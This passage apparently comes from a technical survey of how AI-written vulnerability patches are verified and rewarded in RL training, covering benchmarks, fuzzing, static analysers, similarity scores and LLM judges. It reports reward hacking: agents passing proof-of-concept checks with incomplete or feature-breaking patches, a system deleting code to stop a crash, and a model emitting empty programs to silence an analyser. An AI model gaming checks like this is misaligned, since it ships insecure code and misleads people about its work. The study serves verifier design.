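Shen and colleagues found that the agent's patch left two problems. First, the virtual machine has several routines that read arguments, and the agent had protected only one, so a similar assignment to an array still caused an out-of-bounds read. Second, if the first argument is an array, it passes the agent's check, and the virtual machine unpacks it as though it were the whole argument list. The program then computes its answer from the wrong values without crashing. PoC variants could expose the first problem, but finding the second requires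 a test that checks the program's output.

The mruby bug comes from SEC-bench, a benchmark of C and C++ vulnerabilities that accepts a patch if the PoC no longer triggers a sanitizer error. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, passed 97.3% of the benchmark's 300 tasks when running GPT-5.6 Sol, and 81% of the passing patches changed a function on the crash stack. Such a change can be correct, since the maintainers' own fix is on the crash stack in 208 of the tasks. In the other 92 tasks, the maintainers' fix is elsewhere, but 64% of the agent's patches still changed a crash-stack function and passed.

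A hand review suggests that many patches SEC-bench accepts are wrong. In *CONTRAFIX*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested their repair system, ContraFix, and several others on 200 SEC-bench tasks. Two reviewers read every accepted patch from ContraFix and from AgenticRepair, the strongest competitor, without knowing which system had written it. They judged 107 of ContraFix's 184 patches correct and 47 of AgenticRepair's 150.

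The two systems tended to fail in different ways. ContraFix's wrong patches were more often incomplete (44) than harmful to valid behaviour (33). In gpac, a multimedia library, it protected one function that updates a table of media samples but not the related functions that need the same protection. AgenticRepair made broader changes, and 81 of its 150 accepted patches rejected or altered valid input. ContraFix's patch for OpenJPEG, an image library, also rejected valid input. One image format allows the three fields in its header to be on one line or several, but the patch blocked the malicious file by requiring all three on the same line, so the library refused valid images.

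### Testing patches with fuzzing

Shen and colleagues built PatchBench, a benchmark of 213 tasks from 32 C and C++ projects. In every task, the original fix is in a function outside the crash stack, so an agent can't find the function to fix just by reading the sanitizer report. They moved each bug into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, which makes it harder for a model to recall the published fix. They also prepared each reference patch by hand, because recorded fixes can be wrong. For example, one for the graphics library Skia stopped the PoC from working only by changing how the fuzzing setup interpreted its input.

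The test inputs come from fuzzing the vulnerable program in two ten-minute stages. The first uses ConcFuzz, a fuzzer that starts from the proof of concept (PoC), follows its path through the program up to a chosen branch, and then diverges. The second uses the project's usual fuzzer, which explores more widely. The first stage found a median of 33 new PoC variants per vulnerability, and the second found a median of 4.

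They then run every input on the vulnerable program and on the reference-patched one. An input that triggers the reported crash only in the vulnerable program goes into the crashing collection. An input that causes no sanitizer error in either goes into the benign collection. PatchBench accepts a patch if it meets all of these conditions:

- No input in the crashing collection causes a sanitizer error.
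- No input in the benign collection causes one either.
- For every benign input, the program's output matches that of the reference-patched program.
- The patched program passes every unit test that the reference-patched program passes.

To compare outputs, Shen and colleagues modified the fuzzing programs to record what the project's code computed, such as decoded values or the contents of files. They ran the reference-patched program three times and discarded inputs whose output varied.

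PatchBench doesn't compare outputs for the crashing collection, where a patch may either refuse an input or process it safely. For the record parser, refusing an oversized name and shortening it would both be acceptable. But a patch could also return a corrupted name for such a file, and no output comparison would catch it.

Shen and colleagues tested 11 agents. The table shows how the pass rates of four of them fall as the checks become stricter.

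| Agent and model | Original PoC | All crashing inputs | All checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of all 11 agents | 83.1% | 65.9% | 45.3% |

Scoring by the original PoC alone inflates the solve rate by a factor of 1.83 on average. It also misranks models. GPT-5 scores far higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash by this measure but solves slightly fewer tasks.

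A PoC-only reward would work badly for training an agent as strong as Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol. At a pass rate of 97.2%, all eight attempts would pass in about 80% of groups of eight, or more if the failures were concentrated in a few tasks. Those groups provide no training signal for GRPO. In the other groups, GRPO would reinforce the passing patches, about 39% of which would be wrong, going by the benchmark.

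Of the 81 Codex patches that stopped the PoC but failed PatchBench's other checks, 41 had an incomplete guard near the crash. In RDKit, a chemistry library, Codex enlarged one array just before it would have overflowed, but other inputs could carry the same bad values into different arrays. Other agents broke working features. Claude Code stopped an overflow in assimp, a library that imports 3D models, by rewriting a loop, but this changed the number of faces in the resulting model. Buttercup, a repair system from DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, stopped an overflow in the network analyser nDPI by deleting the code that extracts details of encrypted connections.

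Patches failed output comparison more often than any other check on benign behaviour. Its average pass rate was 75.5%, compared with 79.9% for unit tests and 95.7% for sanitizer errors on benign inputs. Without output comparison, the average solve rate would have been 8.1 percentage points higher. Shen and colleagues read the 18 Codex patches that failed only this check and judged all of them wrong.

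PatchBench still accepts some wrong patches. Its manual review found that 7.1% of the accepted patches from Codex, and 6.8% of those from Atlantis, an AI Cyber Challenge system, leave the root cause partly unfixed. Fuzzing had not produced inputs that exercised what these patches changed.

The factor of 1.83 probably doesn't apply to vulnerabilities in general. PatchBench selects bugs that are fixed away from the crash site, and these are the bugs for which a guard at the crash site is most likely to be wrong. Only 92 of SEC-bench's 300 tasks are of this kind. A larger budget wouldn't close the gap, since raising the limit from $5 to $25 per task increased Codex's solve rate only from 59.2% to 61.5%.

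AutoPatchBench, a 2025 benchmark from Meta, also uses fuzzing and differential tests. According to Shen and colleagues, it runs only an undirected fuzzer, which rarely finds more inputs that trigger the target bug. Their own two stages had medians of 33 and 4, which supports this criticism. AutoPatchBench compares values inside functions rather than the program's final output, even though a correct patch may reach the same output through different intermediate values.

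### Testing what the maintainers intended

A patch can also stop the crash by rejecting something the program should support. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) gives the example of GH-13094, a bug in PHP's `range()` function, which returns a list of values between two endpoints.

PHP's `range` function accepts numbers and strings, and has to decide whether to treat its arguments as strings. PHP represents each type internally by a number, and the vulnerable code added the two arguments' type numbers and compared the sum with a threshold. According to Le and colleagues, the call `range(9.9, [])`, with a number and an empty array, caused PHP to treat a value that wasn't a string as one and crash.

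The maintainers replaced the addition with a direct check for mixed types. Le and colleagues compare this fix with a more defensive patch, which checks the types just before the unsafe string access and throws an error unless both arguments are strings. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's existing tests. But PHP is supposed to accept a mixed call such as `range(9.9, '0')`, convert the string to a number and return a list of numbers, while the defensive patch throws an error. The maintainers had added a test that compares the result of this call with the exact list they expected. Of these checks, only that test distinguishes the two patches.

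To find out how common such patches are, Le and colleagues collected 112 bugs from 84 projects in C/C++, Go and Rust, each with a developer's test. Their verifier builds the patched program, runs the PoC ten times in case the bug is intermittent, and runs the regression tests. It then adds the developer's test and runs the suite again. They tested three Claude models with the same agent software, giving them the bug description and build instructions but not the PoC.

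| Model | PoC | Regression tests | Developer's test | PoC passes that fail the developer's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 77.7% | 97.3% | 43.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.8% | 94.6% | 48.2% | 43.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.2% | 94.6% | 60.7% | 32.7% |

The regression tests hardly distinguish the models, presumably because existing tests rarely cover the exact behaviour a security fix changes. Even for the newest model, a third of the patches that pass the PoC check fail the developer's test.

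Le and colleagues write that the developer's-test rate improved much more slowly than the PoC rate, but over the whole period it rose by 16.9 points and the PoC rate by 12.5. It did rise more slowly between the first two models. The two rates were still 29.5 points apart at the end. Each model attempted each bug once, so small differences could be due to chance.

Patches that passed the developer's test nearly always passed the PoC check too. Across all the controlled experiments, which produced 734 outcomes, only one patch passed the developer's test but failed the PoC check.

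### Why a Python benchmark found fewer wrong patches

*Vul4Py* (Bui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for tests. The benchmark has an exploit test and a set of functional tests for each of 100 vulnerabilities from 60 Python projects. The exploit test comes from the maintainers' fix commit and must fail on the vulnerable version and pass on the fixed one. The functional tests are the project's other tests, which must pass on both versions.

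In one study, six repair systems produced a total of 119 patches that passed the exploit test, and 104 of these also passed the functional tests. Two of the researchers compared each of the 104 with the maintainers' fix and judged 98 (94%) to be equivalent. The other six patches left out conditions that the maintainers' fixes handled but the tests didn't cover.

The 94% figure is for patches that passed a strong set of checks. It is close to PatchBench's result with its full set of checks, where about 93% of the accepted Codex patches were judged complete. The benchmarks differ more in how many patches stop the exploit but fail another check. In Vul4Py, the functional tests rejected 13% of the patches that had passed the exploit test. In PatchBench, the additional checks rejected 45% of the patches that had stopped the PoC, averaged over the agents.

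One likely reason is that Vul4Py's exploit test is written by developers. It checks the behavior the maintainers intended near the bug, so it should already reject many patches that would pass a PoC check. PatchBench and Le and colleagues start with only a PoC, which leaves more wrong patches for the later checks to catch.

Another difference is that Bui and colleagues told the systems which files and lines the maintainers had changed. PatchBench's tasks are difficult largely because the agent has to find the mistake, and about half of the failed Codex patches had a guard in the wrong place. The Vul4Py agents could also run both sets of tests and revise a patch that broke something.

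The systems in Vul4Py may also have succeeded mainly on easier bugs. The best agent, OpenHands with Claude Sonnet 4, passed both sets of tests on 43 of the 100 vulnerabilities. A more capable model would attempt harder fixes, which can go wrong in more ways, so the 94% might not hold for them. No experiment has varied these factors separately, but the location hints and the stronger exploit test probably account for most of the gap.

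Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues (2026), in *CWE-bench*, use a similar pair of checks without the hints. Their benchmark has 250 tasks covering 185 types of weakness in eight programming languages. They add new vulnerabilities to real projects and give the agent a description of the system and the attackers it should resist. The agent has to find the vulnerabilities itself and has no internet access. The reward for the final state of the repository is

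$$R = S \cdot F$$

where *S* is 1 if the patch blocks the exploits and *F* is 1 if the functionality tests still pass. Because the two are multiplied, an agent gets nothing for blocking the exploit by breaking the software, or for leaving working software vulnerable.

The best system, Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, succeeded in 67.1% of attempts and solved 79.2% of tasks at least once in four attempts. It passed all four attempts on 132 tasks, failed all four on 52 and had mixed results on 66. In GRPO training with groups of four, only those 66 tasks (26%) would provide a training signal. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which succeeded in 57.6% of attempts, had mixed results on 92 tasks.

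### When a correct patch fails

Stricter checks also reject more correct patches. A patch to the record parser could shorten an oversized name to 32 bytes, store the new length and refuse truncated files. That patch is safe for every input, but it fails a developer's test that requires a return value of −1 for a 33-byte name.

Under GRPO, rejecting a correct patch trains the model against it. If three of eight patches are correct but the verifier accepts only the one that follows the maintainers' choice, training discourages the two valid alternatives as much as the five wrong patches.

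Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues require that an agent be able to infer every tested behaviour from the task's instructions. This rule is reasonable for developers' tests too. The PHP test meets it, because `range()` is meant to accept mixed arguments. It is less clear whether the parser test does. The function already returns −1 for an empty file, which suggests how to report bad input, but a sentence in the task description would make this explicit.

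Existing regression tests can also be wrong, because some check for behaviour that a security fix has to change. Liu and colleagues examined 59 ContraFix failures on PATCHEVAL and judged that 26 of the patches were logically consistent with the maintainers' fix. Ten of these failed tests that required the old behaviour, such as silently accepting malformed input. The other 16 failed because of problems in the test environment that made even the maintainers' patch fail. The researchers were judging their own system's failures, so 26 may be somewhat too high. Running every test on the reference-patched program first, and dropping those that fail, would remove both kinds of error.

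A correct patch can also fail because of how the verifier installs a test. In Fiber, a web framework written in Go, an agent fixed the bug correctly and also updated a test file. The maintainers' commit changed the same lines of that file. When the verifier tried to apply the maintainers' test as a text patch, the two changes conflicted, and the verifier recorded a failure. In one complete run by Le and colleagues, about 32% of cases had such conflicts. To prevent them, they restore the original version of every file that the maintainers' test changes before applying the test.

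Exact output comparison can fail a correct patch over details such as the wording of an error message. PatchBench reduces this risk by comparing only outputs on benign inputs and discarding unstable ones. All 18 Codex patches that failed only the output comparison were wrong, but with so few cases the true share of false rejects could be as high as 15%. Bui and colleagues suspect that some of the 15 patches that Vul4Py's functional tests rejected were correct, but they hand-checked only the accepted patches, so the rate of false rejects is unknown.

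### Building a primary reward from these checks

These results favour a pass/fail reward that requires every check to succeed. The patched program should build, and no PoC variant should trigger a sanitizer error. It should pass the regression tests that the reference-patched program passes, and a developer's test if the agent could have inferred that test's requirements. On benign inputs, it should cause no new sanitizer errors and produce the same output as the reference-patched program. Before using a task for training, the designer should confirm that the vulnerable program fails the combined check and that the reference patch passes it.

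When there is no reference patch, a verifier can compare the patched program's outputs with the vulnerable program's. Shen and colleagues suggest this for patching systems in everyday use, but it is a weaker check than comparing against a reference patch, because a correct fix sometimes has to change the program's output. For example, the vulnerable mruby compiler can make a program compute wrong results without crashing, and a correct fix would change those results.

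Much of the work happens only once per task, because PatchBench's 20 minutes of fuzzing use only the vulnerable program and every rollout can share the resulting inputs. For each rollout, the verifier has to rebuild the program, repeat the original PoC about ten times, run roughly 40 variants and the benign inputs, and run the test suite. Building and testing will usually take most of the time. Le and colleagues limited their dataset to projects where building and testing took less than half an hour in total. At half an hour per rollout, a training step with 1,000 patching rollouts, about the number of security rollouts in Xiaomi's mixture, would need 500 machine-hours, compared with about 83 at five minutes per rollout.

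A verifier can save time by reusing compiled files and stopping at the first failed check. Fuzzing every new patch for 20 minutes would add 333 machine-hours per 1,000 rollouts. It may still be worth fuzzing a sample of the patches that pass every other check, because inputs generated before a patch existed may never reach the code it adds. Expert reviewers of patches from the AI Cyber Challenge also found errors that automatic checks had missed.

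If a build times out or a test can't be applied, the verifier should record a pipeline error, as Le and colleagues recommend. The training system can then exclude that rollout from the group. Scoring the rollout as a failure would penalise patches in slow projects even when they are correct.

The agent needs the source code, build commands and existing regression tests, and usually the original PoC, much as a human engineer would. The designer should withhold from the agent the reference patch, the developer's test, the PoC variants, and the benign inputs with their expected outputs.

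When Le and colleagues gave an agent the PoC for the Go bugs as readable source code, the agent's PoC pass rate rose from 69.4% to 95.2%, but its developer's-test rate rose only from 41.9% to 48.4%. Seeing the PoC helped the agent pass that check much more than it helped the agent write the fix the maintainers wanted. Giving the agent the PoC changed neither rate for the C and C++ bugs, where the PoC was usually an opaque binary file and the agent already had a sanitizer report.

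Vul4Py's agents could run all the tests, and most of their accepted patches were still correct, but those agents weren't being trained on the results. A model in training attempts the same tasks many times and could gradually learn what even a hidden test requires, because the reward shows whether each attempt passed. Drawing a new sample of variants and benign inputs each time a task comes up would make the tests harder to learn. All the rollouts in a group should be tested on the same sample, though, or identical patches could receive different rewards.

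## Static analysis and similarity to a known fix as reward signals

The checks in the previous section need a program that builds and, in most cases, an input that triggers the bug. Many vulnerabilities in datasets of fix commits have neither. In *SeCuRepair*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give this as their reason for training a repair model without running any code. They accept that execution is the better check, but requiring it would exclude much of the available data.

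Two other reward signals take less compute and need only source code. A static analyser checks the patched program for likely defects, and a similarity score measures how closely a patch resembles the reference patch.

### How a static analyser reaches a warning

The simplest rules match patterns in the code. Bandit, an analyser for Python, warns about risky constructs such as calls to `eval`, unsafe ways of starting other programs, and weak cryptography. A match doesn't show whether an attacker can reach the code.

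Data-flow analysis is more selective. It tracks values from a source, where untrusted input enters the program, to a sink, an operation that such input makes dangerous. *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an analyser that finds SQL injection, a bug that lets an attacker insert commands into a database query. The analyser first converts the program to a form in which each variable gets its value only once, which makes the origin of every value clear. It then searches the possible orders of execution for paths from user input to the database call, and warns if a path has no safeguard. The usual safeguard is a parameterised query, which sends the user's values to the database separately from the SQL text.

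An analyser has to make assumptions about functions whose code it lacks and about safeguards it doesn't recognise. Yao and colleagues chose cautious assumptions, which lead to more false warnings but fewer missed bugs. They say that other tools, including Bandit and GitHub's CodeQL, put more emphasis on avoiding false warnings.

### Warnings that disappear without a fix

This function lists the items in a shop's database, sorted by a column that the user names in a web request.

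```python
def list_items(db, column):
    query = "SELECT name, price FROM items ORDER BY " + column
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()
```

An attacker can send an SQL expression instead of a column name and work out the contents of other tables from the order in which the items come back. Suppose an analyser has a pattern rule against joining SQL text to a variable with `+`, and a data-flow rule against `column` reaching `db.execute`. Here are four edits a model might make:

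```python
# delete the query
return []

# build the query in a function the analyser cannot follow
query = render("items.sql", column=column)

# rewrite the pattern
query = f"SELECT name, price FROM items ORDER BY {column}"

# correct fix, placed before the original query
if column not in ("name", "price"):
    raise ValueError("unknown column")
```

| Edit | Pattern rule | Data-flow rule | Result |
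|---|---|---|---|
| None | warns | warns | vulnerable |
| Delete the query | silent | silent | safe, but the feature is gone |
| Use `render` | silent | silent | vulnerable |
| Rewrite the pattern | silent | warns | vulnerable |
| Check the column name | warns | warns | fixed |

The `render` function fills in a template, and this analyser doesn't track untrusted data through library functions it can't inspect. The correct fix limits `column` to two harmless words, but the `+` and the data flow remain, and the analyser doesn't treat the check as a safeguard. *CWEval* (2025), a benchmark for secure code generation, also lists false warnings on secure code among the weaknesses of earlier evaluations.

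The standard repair for SQL injection, a parameterised query, would also fail here. It would stop the attack and neither rule would flag it, but the database would treat "price" as text instead of a column name, so the items would come back unsorted. A reward based on warnings would favour this broken version over the correct one.

A vanished warning shows only that the analyser no longer finds the pattern or path it found before. If the original warning was about something other than the target bug, its disappearance is not evidence of a fix. *QLCoder* (2025) reduces this second problem by having an agent write a CodeQL query for a specific CVE. The query must report the vulnerability in the vulnerable version but not in the fixed one. A verifier designer could apply the same test to existing rules and drop those that give the same result on both versions. But a query that passes this test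 may still flag a different correct fix, or miss a flow that a patch has hidden rather than removed.

### Training with an analyser in the reward

Yao and colleagues trained models to write new code, not to repair vulnerabilities. In early experiments with the analyser as the only reward, the model learned to produce empty programs or comments, which trigger no warnings. They then changed the reward to a weighted average of the analyser's score (1 for no warnings, 0 otherwise) and the share of unit tests passed. Code that doesn't run gets −1.

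The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model on two sets of tasks. SecCodePLT+ covers many kinds of weakness, and SafeSQL covers SQL injection.

| Reward | SecCodePLT+: passes tests | No warnings | Both | SafeSQL: passes tests | No warnings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 29.9% | 39.0% | 11.0% | 64.7% | 88.2% | 58.8% |
| Tests only | 78.0% | 34.8% | 28.7% | 87.1% | 5.9% | 3.5% |
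| Analyser only | 34.1% | 83.5% | 28.7% | 63.5% | 100% | 63.5% |
| Tests and analyser | 75.6% | 82.9% | 61.6% | 85.9% | 100% | 85.9% |

Training on functional tests alone left almost no warning-free code on SafeSQL, presumably because building queries with string formatting is an easy way to pass the tests. This is a good reason to use an analyser when the tests don't cover security. However, the same detector provided both the reward and the "no warnings" scores, so the 100% on SafeSQL shows only that the model satisfied that detector, and the code might still be exploitable.

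Training the smallest model, which has half a billion parameters, with the analyser as the only reward raised its share of warning-free code on SecCodePLT+ from 36.0% to 92.7% but lowered its test pass rate from 12.8% to 7.3%.

In *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, Wu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue against using conventional analysers in this kind of training. The tools cover a fixed set of weaknesses and languages, and they are slow when every training step has thousands of rollouts. Many also need code that compiles, but a coding task may ask for only one function. Wu and colleagues instead trained an eight-billion-parameter model to decide whether code contains a given type of weakness.

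That model also makes serious errors. On PrimeVul, a dataset of real C and C++ vulnerabilities, it caught 81% of the vulnerable samples, but only 50% of its warnings were correct. If half of the samples were vulnerable, it must have flagged about 80% of the secure ones too, so it could hardly distinguish secure code from vulnerable code. It did better on the other three datasets.

Their method, SecCoderX, discourages empty programs by comparing each answer with the one the model gave before training. The reward is

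$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{vul}} + r_{\text{len}} + r_{\text{vul}}\,r_{\text{len}}\,(1 + r_{\text{ast}})$$

Here $r_{\text{format}}$ is 1 for correct formatting, and $r_{\text{vul}}$ is 2 if the reward model classifies the code as secure and 0 otherwise. The length term $r_{\text{len}}$ is 1 if the number of lines is similar to the earlier answer's and −2 if it is very different, and $r_{\text{ast}}$ measures structural similarity from 0 to 1. A correctly formatted empty answer gets −3, the earlier answer gets 2 if it is insecure, and an answer classified as secure with the same structure as the earlier one gets 8. This prevents the model from gaming the reward with an empty answer, but nothing in the formula depends on whether the code works, so code with one wrong operator could also get 8.

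Wu and colleagues compared SecCoderX with two older training methods, SafeCoder and ProSec. The results below are for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on CyberSecEval, which measures security with a static analyser, and CWEval, which runs the code.

| Training | Secure, by static analyser | Secure, by running the code | Functional tests passed on CWEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.5% | 33.6% | 60.2% |
| SafeCoder | 67.9% | 19.5% | 41.3% |
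| ProSec | 69.3% | 27.4% | 48.6% |
| SecCoderX | 69.4% | 38.7% | 56.1% |

The three methods score almost equally well on the static analyser, but tests that run the code show that SafeCoder and ProSec made the model less secure than it was before. The same reversal occurs for both methods on the other two models in the comparison. Part of the fall is probably due to broken code failing the security tests, but a user of that code would be no better off. SecCoderX improved security on both measures, though its functional test score on this model fell by about four points.

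*A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation* (2025) explains how such losses arise. It tested four techniques, checking the same generated code for both security and functionality. The techniques often removed the vulnerable lines or produced "garbage code" unrelated to the task, and CodeQL missed several vulnerabilities. The study covers code generation, but the incentive to delete is likely to be at least as strong in repair, where the vulnerable lines are already present.

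*SecureCodeRL* (2026) gives the analyser a smaller role, lowering the reward for code that passes its tests but triggers serious Bandit warnings. The section on choosing the primary reward discusses how to weight such a penalty against tests.

### A deterministic reward built on a code graph

Some static rewards don't depend on warnings. Li, Zhang and colleagues used one to train a seven-billion-parameter model to detect vulnerabilities (*Graph Is the Verifier*, July 2026). They leave repair to future work.

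A tool called Joern turns each project into a code property graph, which combines the program's syntax, control flow and data flow, and gives every node a permanent number. The model queries the graph for a function's callers, the functions it calls, and the paths its data takes. It then submits a report stating whether the function is vulnerable, the type of weakness, and the numbers of the nodes it cites as evidence. The reward is

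$$R = 0.6\,R_{\text{verdict}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{evidence}} + 0.2\,R_{\text{type}}$$

The verdict term is 1 if the verdict matches the known label. The type term is 1 for the exact weakness type and 0.5 for a closely related one. The evidence term compares the nodes the trained model cites with those that a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, cited for the same function, and combines precision and recall into one score. If the stronger model cited four nodes and the trained model cites two of those plus two others, precision and recall are both 0.5, and the evidence term adds 0.1 to the reward.

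Every step compares labels or numbers, so the same report always gets the same reward, and calculating it takes almost no compute. This avoids the changing verdicts that led Xiaomi to reject a language model as judge.

The evidence term seems to matter a lot. Li and colleagues test the model on pairs of a vulnerable function and its patched version, and count a pair as correct only if the model classifies both correctly. A model rewarded only for its verdict got 27.7% of pairs right. Adding the weakness type to the reward raised this to 28.9%, and adding the evidence raised it to 37.8%. The verdict-only model called both versions vulnerable in 31.7% of pairs, while the model trained with the full reward did so in 19.0%.

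Despite the paper's title, the reward checks whether the model chose the same graph nodes as Claude Opus 4.7, not whether the evidence proves a bug. A model that found a different valid argument would therefore lose credit. Most of the reward comes from a label that existed before training. A newly written patch has no such label, so repair can't use this reward unchanged. A graph-based check of patches would probably look for a remaining path from source to sink, and the `render` edit and the column check above could cause the same errors in it as in any data-flow rule.

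### Measuring similarity to the reference patch

A verifier can compare a new patch with a reference patch. Edit similarity measures how much inserting and deleting it would take to turn one into the other. BLEU, a measure from machine translation, counts the short word sequences the two share. CodeBLEU averages four scores: BLEU, a variant of BLEU that gives programming keywords more weight, the overlap between the two syntax trees (the nested structure of statements and expressions), and the overlap in data flow (which values depend on which).

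Masud and colleagues describe two vulnerability repair systems, PairCode and SecRepair, whose rewards combine CodeBLEU with BERTScore, a learned measure of text similarity. SWE-RL, a system for fixing general software issues, also replaces execution with a similarity reward.

The record parser from the first section shows what can go wrong. Its reference patch is

```c
if (in[0] > sizeof r->name || in[0] > size - 1) return -1;
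```

A valid fix could look quite different:

```c
size_t n = in[0];
if (n >= size) return -1;
if (n > 32) return -1;
```

This accepts and rejects the same files as the reference patch. A near-copy that leaves out the second condition, `if (in[0] > sizeof r->name) return -1;`, still reads past the end of a truncated file. The table gives edit similarity, which is twice the length of the longest common subsequence divided by the combined length of the two versions, with lengths measured in tokens (words and symbols).

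| Patch | Correct? | Similarity of added lines | Similarity of whole function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-copy missing one condition | no | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| `return -1;`, which disables the parser | no | 0.28 | 0.85 |
| Valid fix written differently | yes | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| No change | no | 0 | 0.81 |

The valid fix scores barely higher than leaving the bug alone, and lower than disabling the parser, when similarity is measured over the whole function. If these four attempts formed a GRPO group, the near-copy would have an advantage of +1.68, while the valid fix, the only correct patch, would have −0.69. Comparing only the added lines puts the valid fix above the disabled parser but still well below the near-copy.

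Comparing syntax trees and data flow would reduce the penalty for introducing the variable `n`, but it wouldn't solve the main problem. A secure program and an insecure one can differ by a single condition, and any score that averages over the whole function will treat this as a small difference.

Similarity rewards rarely give every attempt in a group the same score, so GRPO gets a training signal from nearly every group, even on hard tasks. But when every patch in a group is wrong, the model learns to prefer the wrong patches that look most like the reference.

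### SeCuRepair's reward and results

Yang and colleagues designed SeCuRepair's reward to be less dependent on wording. A patch that doesn't parse gets 0. Any other patch gets the mean of four similarities to the reference:

$$R = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\text{BLEU} + \text{Sim}_{\text{AST}} + \text{Sim}_{\text{DFG}} + \text{Sim}_{\text{CFG}}\right)$$

$\text{Sim}_{\text{AST}}$ is the share of the reference's syntax subtrees that also appear in the new patch, and $\text{Sim}_{\text{DFG}}$ is the same share for data-flow connections. $\text{Sim}_{\text{CFG}}$ compares control flow, the orders in which statements can run. Comparing two control-flow graphs exactly would be too slow, so the system approximates the comparison by counting matching neighbourhoods.

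The syntax and data-flow terms don't penalize extra code. A patch that contains everything in the reference plus a statement that breaks the program could still get the maximum score on both. The BLEU and control-flow terms would fall, but perhaps not by much in a long function.

Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, first learns to imitate explanations and patches written by GPT-5 mini. It then trains with GRPO, making eight attempts per vulnerability. The first tasks have reference fixes that change only one or two separate places in the function, and larger fixes come later.

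On Big-Vul, a dataset of C and C++ fix commits, a model trained by imitation alone scored 29.6% on CodeBLEU, and RL raised its score to 36.1%. The best older system, VulMaster, scored 26.3%. But most of CodeBLEU's components are also in the reward, so some of the gain from RL comes from training directly on parts of the metric.

Some evidence suggests that SeCuRepair learned more than the wording of the code. When Yang and colleagues renamed a local variable in each vulnerable function, VulMaster's score fell by 14.75% and SeCuRepair's by only 3.39%. For a null-pointer bug in TensorFlow, SeCuRepair also wrote a valid check that differed in form from the maintainers'.

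The human evaluation is more informative about correctness. Four people experienced in software security and C/C++ compared patches for 309 vulnerabilities with the reference patches and scored how closely the behaviour matched. They were not told which system had written each patch.

| Score | SeCuRepair | GPT-4o | VulMaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: same behaviour | 31 | 19 | 3 |
| 4: nearly the same | 24 | 31 | 12 |
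| 3: partial fix or superfluous logic | 124 | 104 | 47 |
| 1 or 2: poor | 130 | 155 | 247 |

Yang and colleagues count patches scoring 3 or above as workable drafts, and 58% of SeCuRepair's patches qualify. That standard is reasonable for a tool whose suggestions a developer will finish, but too generous for a verifier, because an incomplete security fix may leave the program open to attack. Only 18% of SeCuRepair's patches scored 4 or 5, compared with 16% for GPT-4o, a general model with no training for this task. The study didn't include a pre-RL version of SeCuRepair, so we can't tell how many correct patches the similarity reward added.

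The reference fix may also be wrong, which is common in the Big-Vul dataset. If a recorded "fix" is an unrelated change from the same commit, a similarity reward trains the model to reproduce that change. Even when the reference is good, the model may score highly by reproducing a patch it has memorised.

Masud and colleagues still recommend similarity for vulnerability repair when patches can't be run, but warn against treating it as evidence of correctness. They also suggest measuring how well similarity agrees with execution where both are available. For a patching dataset, this could mean building a few hundred of the programs, running the full set of checks on several patches for each, and counting how often the more similar patch is the one that passes. If incorrect near-copies of the known fix often score higher than valid fixes, similarity is unlikely to be a safe reward for the programs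 that can't be built.

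## Language models as judges of patches

An analyser's warnings and similarity to a known fix cannot establish that an unfamiliar patch works. A language model can at least read the patch and follow its logic, without a build, a PoC or a test suite. Training could then use many more issues, including those without tests. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *Scalable Supervising Software Agents with Patch Reasoner* that only about 28% of the resolved issues they collected from popular Python projects came with tests.

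### What the judge has to go on

Suppose an LLM judge has to grade this patch to the record parser:

```c
if (in[0] > 32) return -1;
```

The patch stops the original overflow, but the program still reads past the end of a truncated file. A judge's chance of detecting this depends largely on the information it gets.

| Judge | Information | What could reveal the missing check |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted judge | The patch, usually with a description of the bug | Its own analysis of what happens when the file is short |
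| Judge with a reference or rubric | Also the reference patch, or a list of requirements | The reference patch's second condition |
| Trained verifier | The patch, after training on many patches labelled by tests | Similar mistakes in its training data, or a better patch in the same batch |
| Judge with execution | The patch and the results of running it | A sanitizer error on a truncated file |

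A prompted judge takes the least work to set up but has the hardest task, because a length check just before a copy looks like a correct fix even when the patch leaves something out. A reference patch makes the omission easier to spot, but it may also lead the judge to reject valid fixes that look different. With execution results, the judge only has to decide whether the program's behaviour is acceptable, rather than also having to predict it.

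### Vul-R2: a judge's verdict in the reward

*Vul-R2* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) uses a prompted judge to train a 14-billion-parameter model to repair vulnerabilities. The model gets a vulnerable C or C++ function with details of the vulnerability and writes the repaired code. It first learns to imitate explanations written by OpenAI's o3, which could check its answers against the human fix.

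RL then has two stages. In the first, the model answers a multiple-choice question whose options are the human fix and wrong answers the model produced itself. It has to write out the code as well as choose a letter. In the second, it repairs the function without any options. Both stages compute advantages with GRPO's formula, using groups of 8 attempts in the first stage and 16 in the second, and penalise the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

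The reward for an answer is

$$R = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the judge says the bug is not fixed} \\ 1 + \text{Sim} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where Sim is the similarity to the human fix, from 0 to 1. The model gets another +1 or −1 for following the required format.

The judge's verdict is the primary reward here. Changing it from "not fixed" to "fixed" adds at least 3, while similarity adds at most 1 and serves only to rank the accepted answers.

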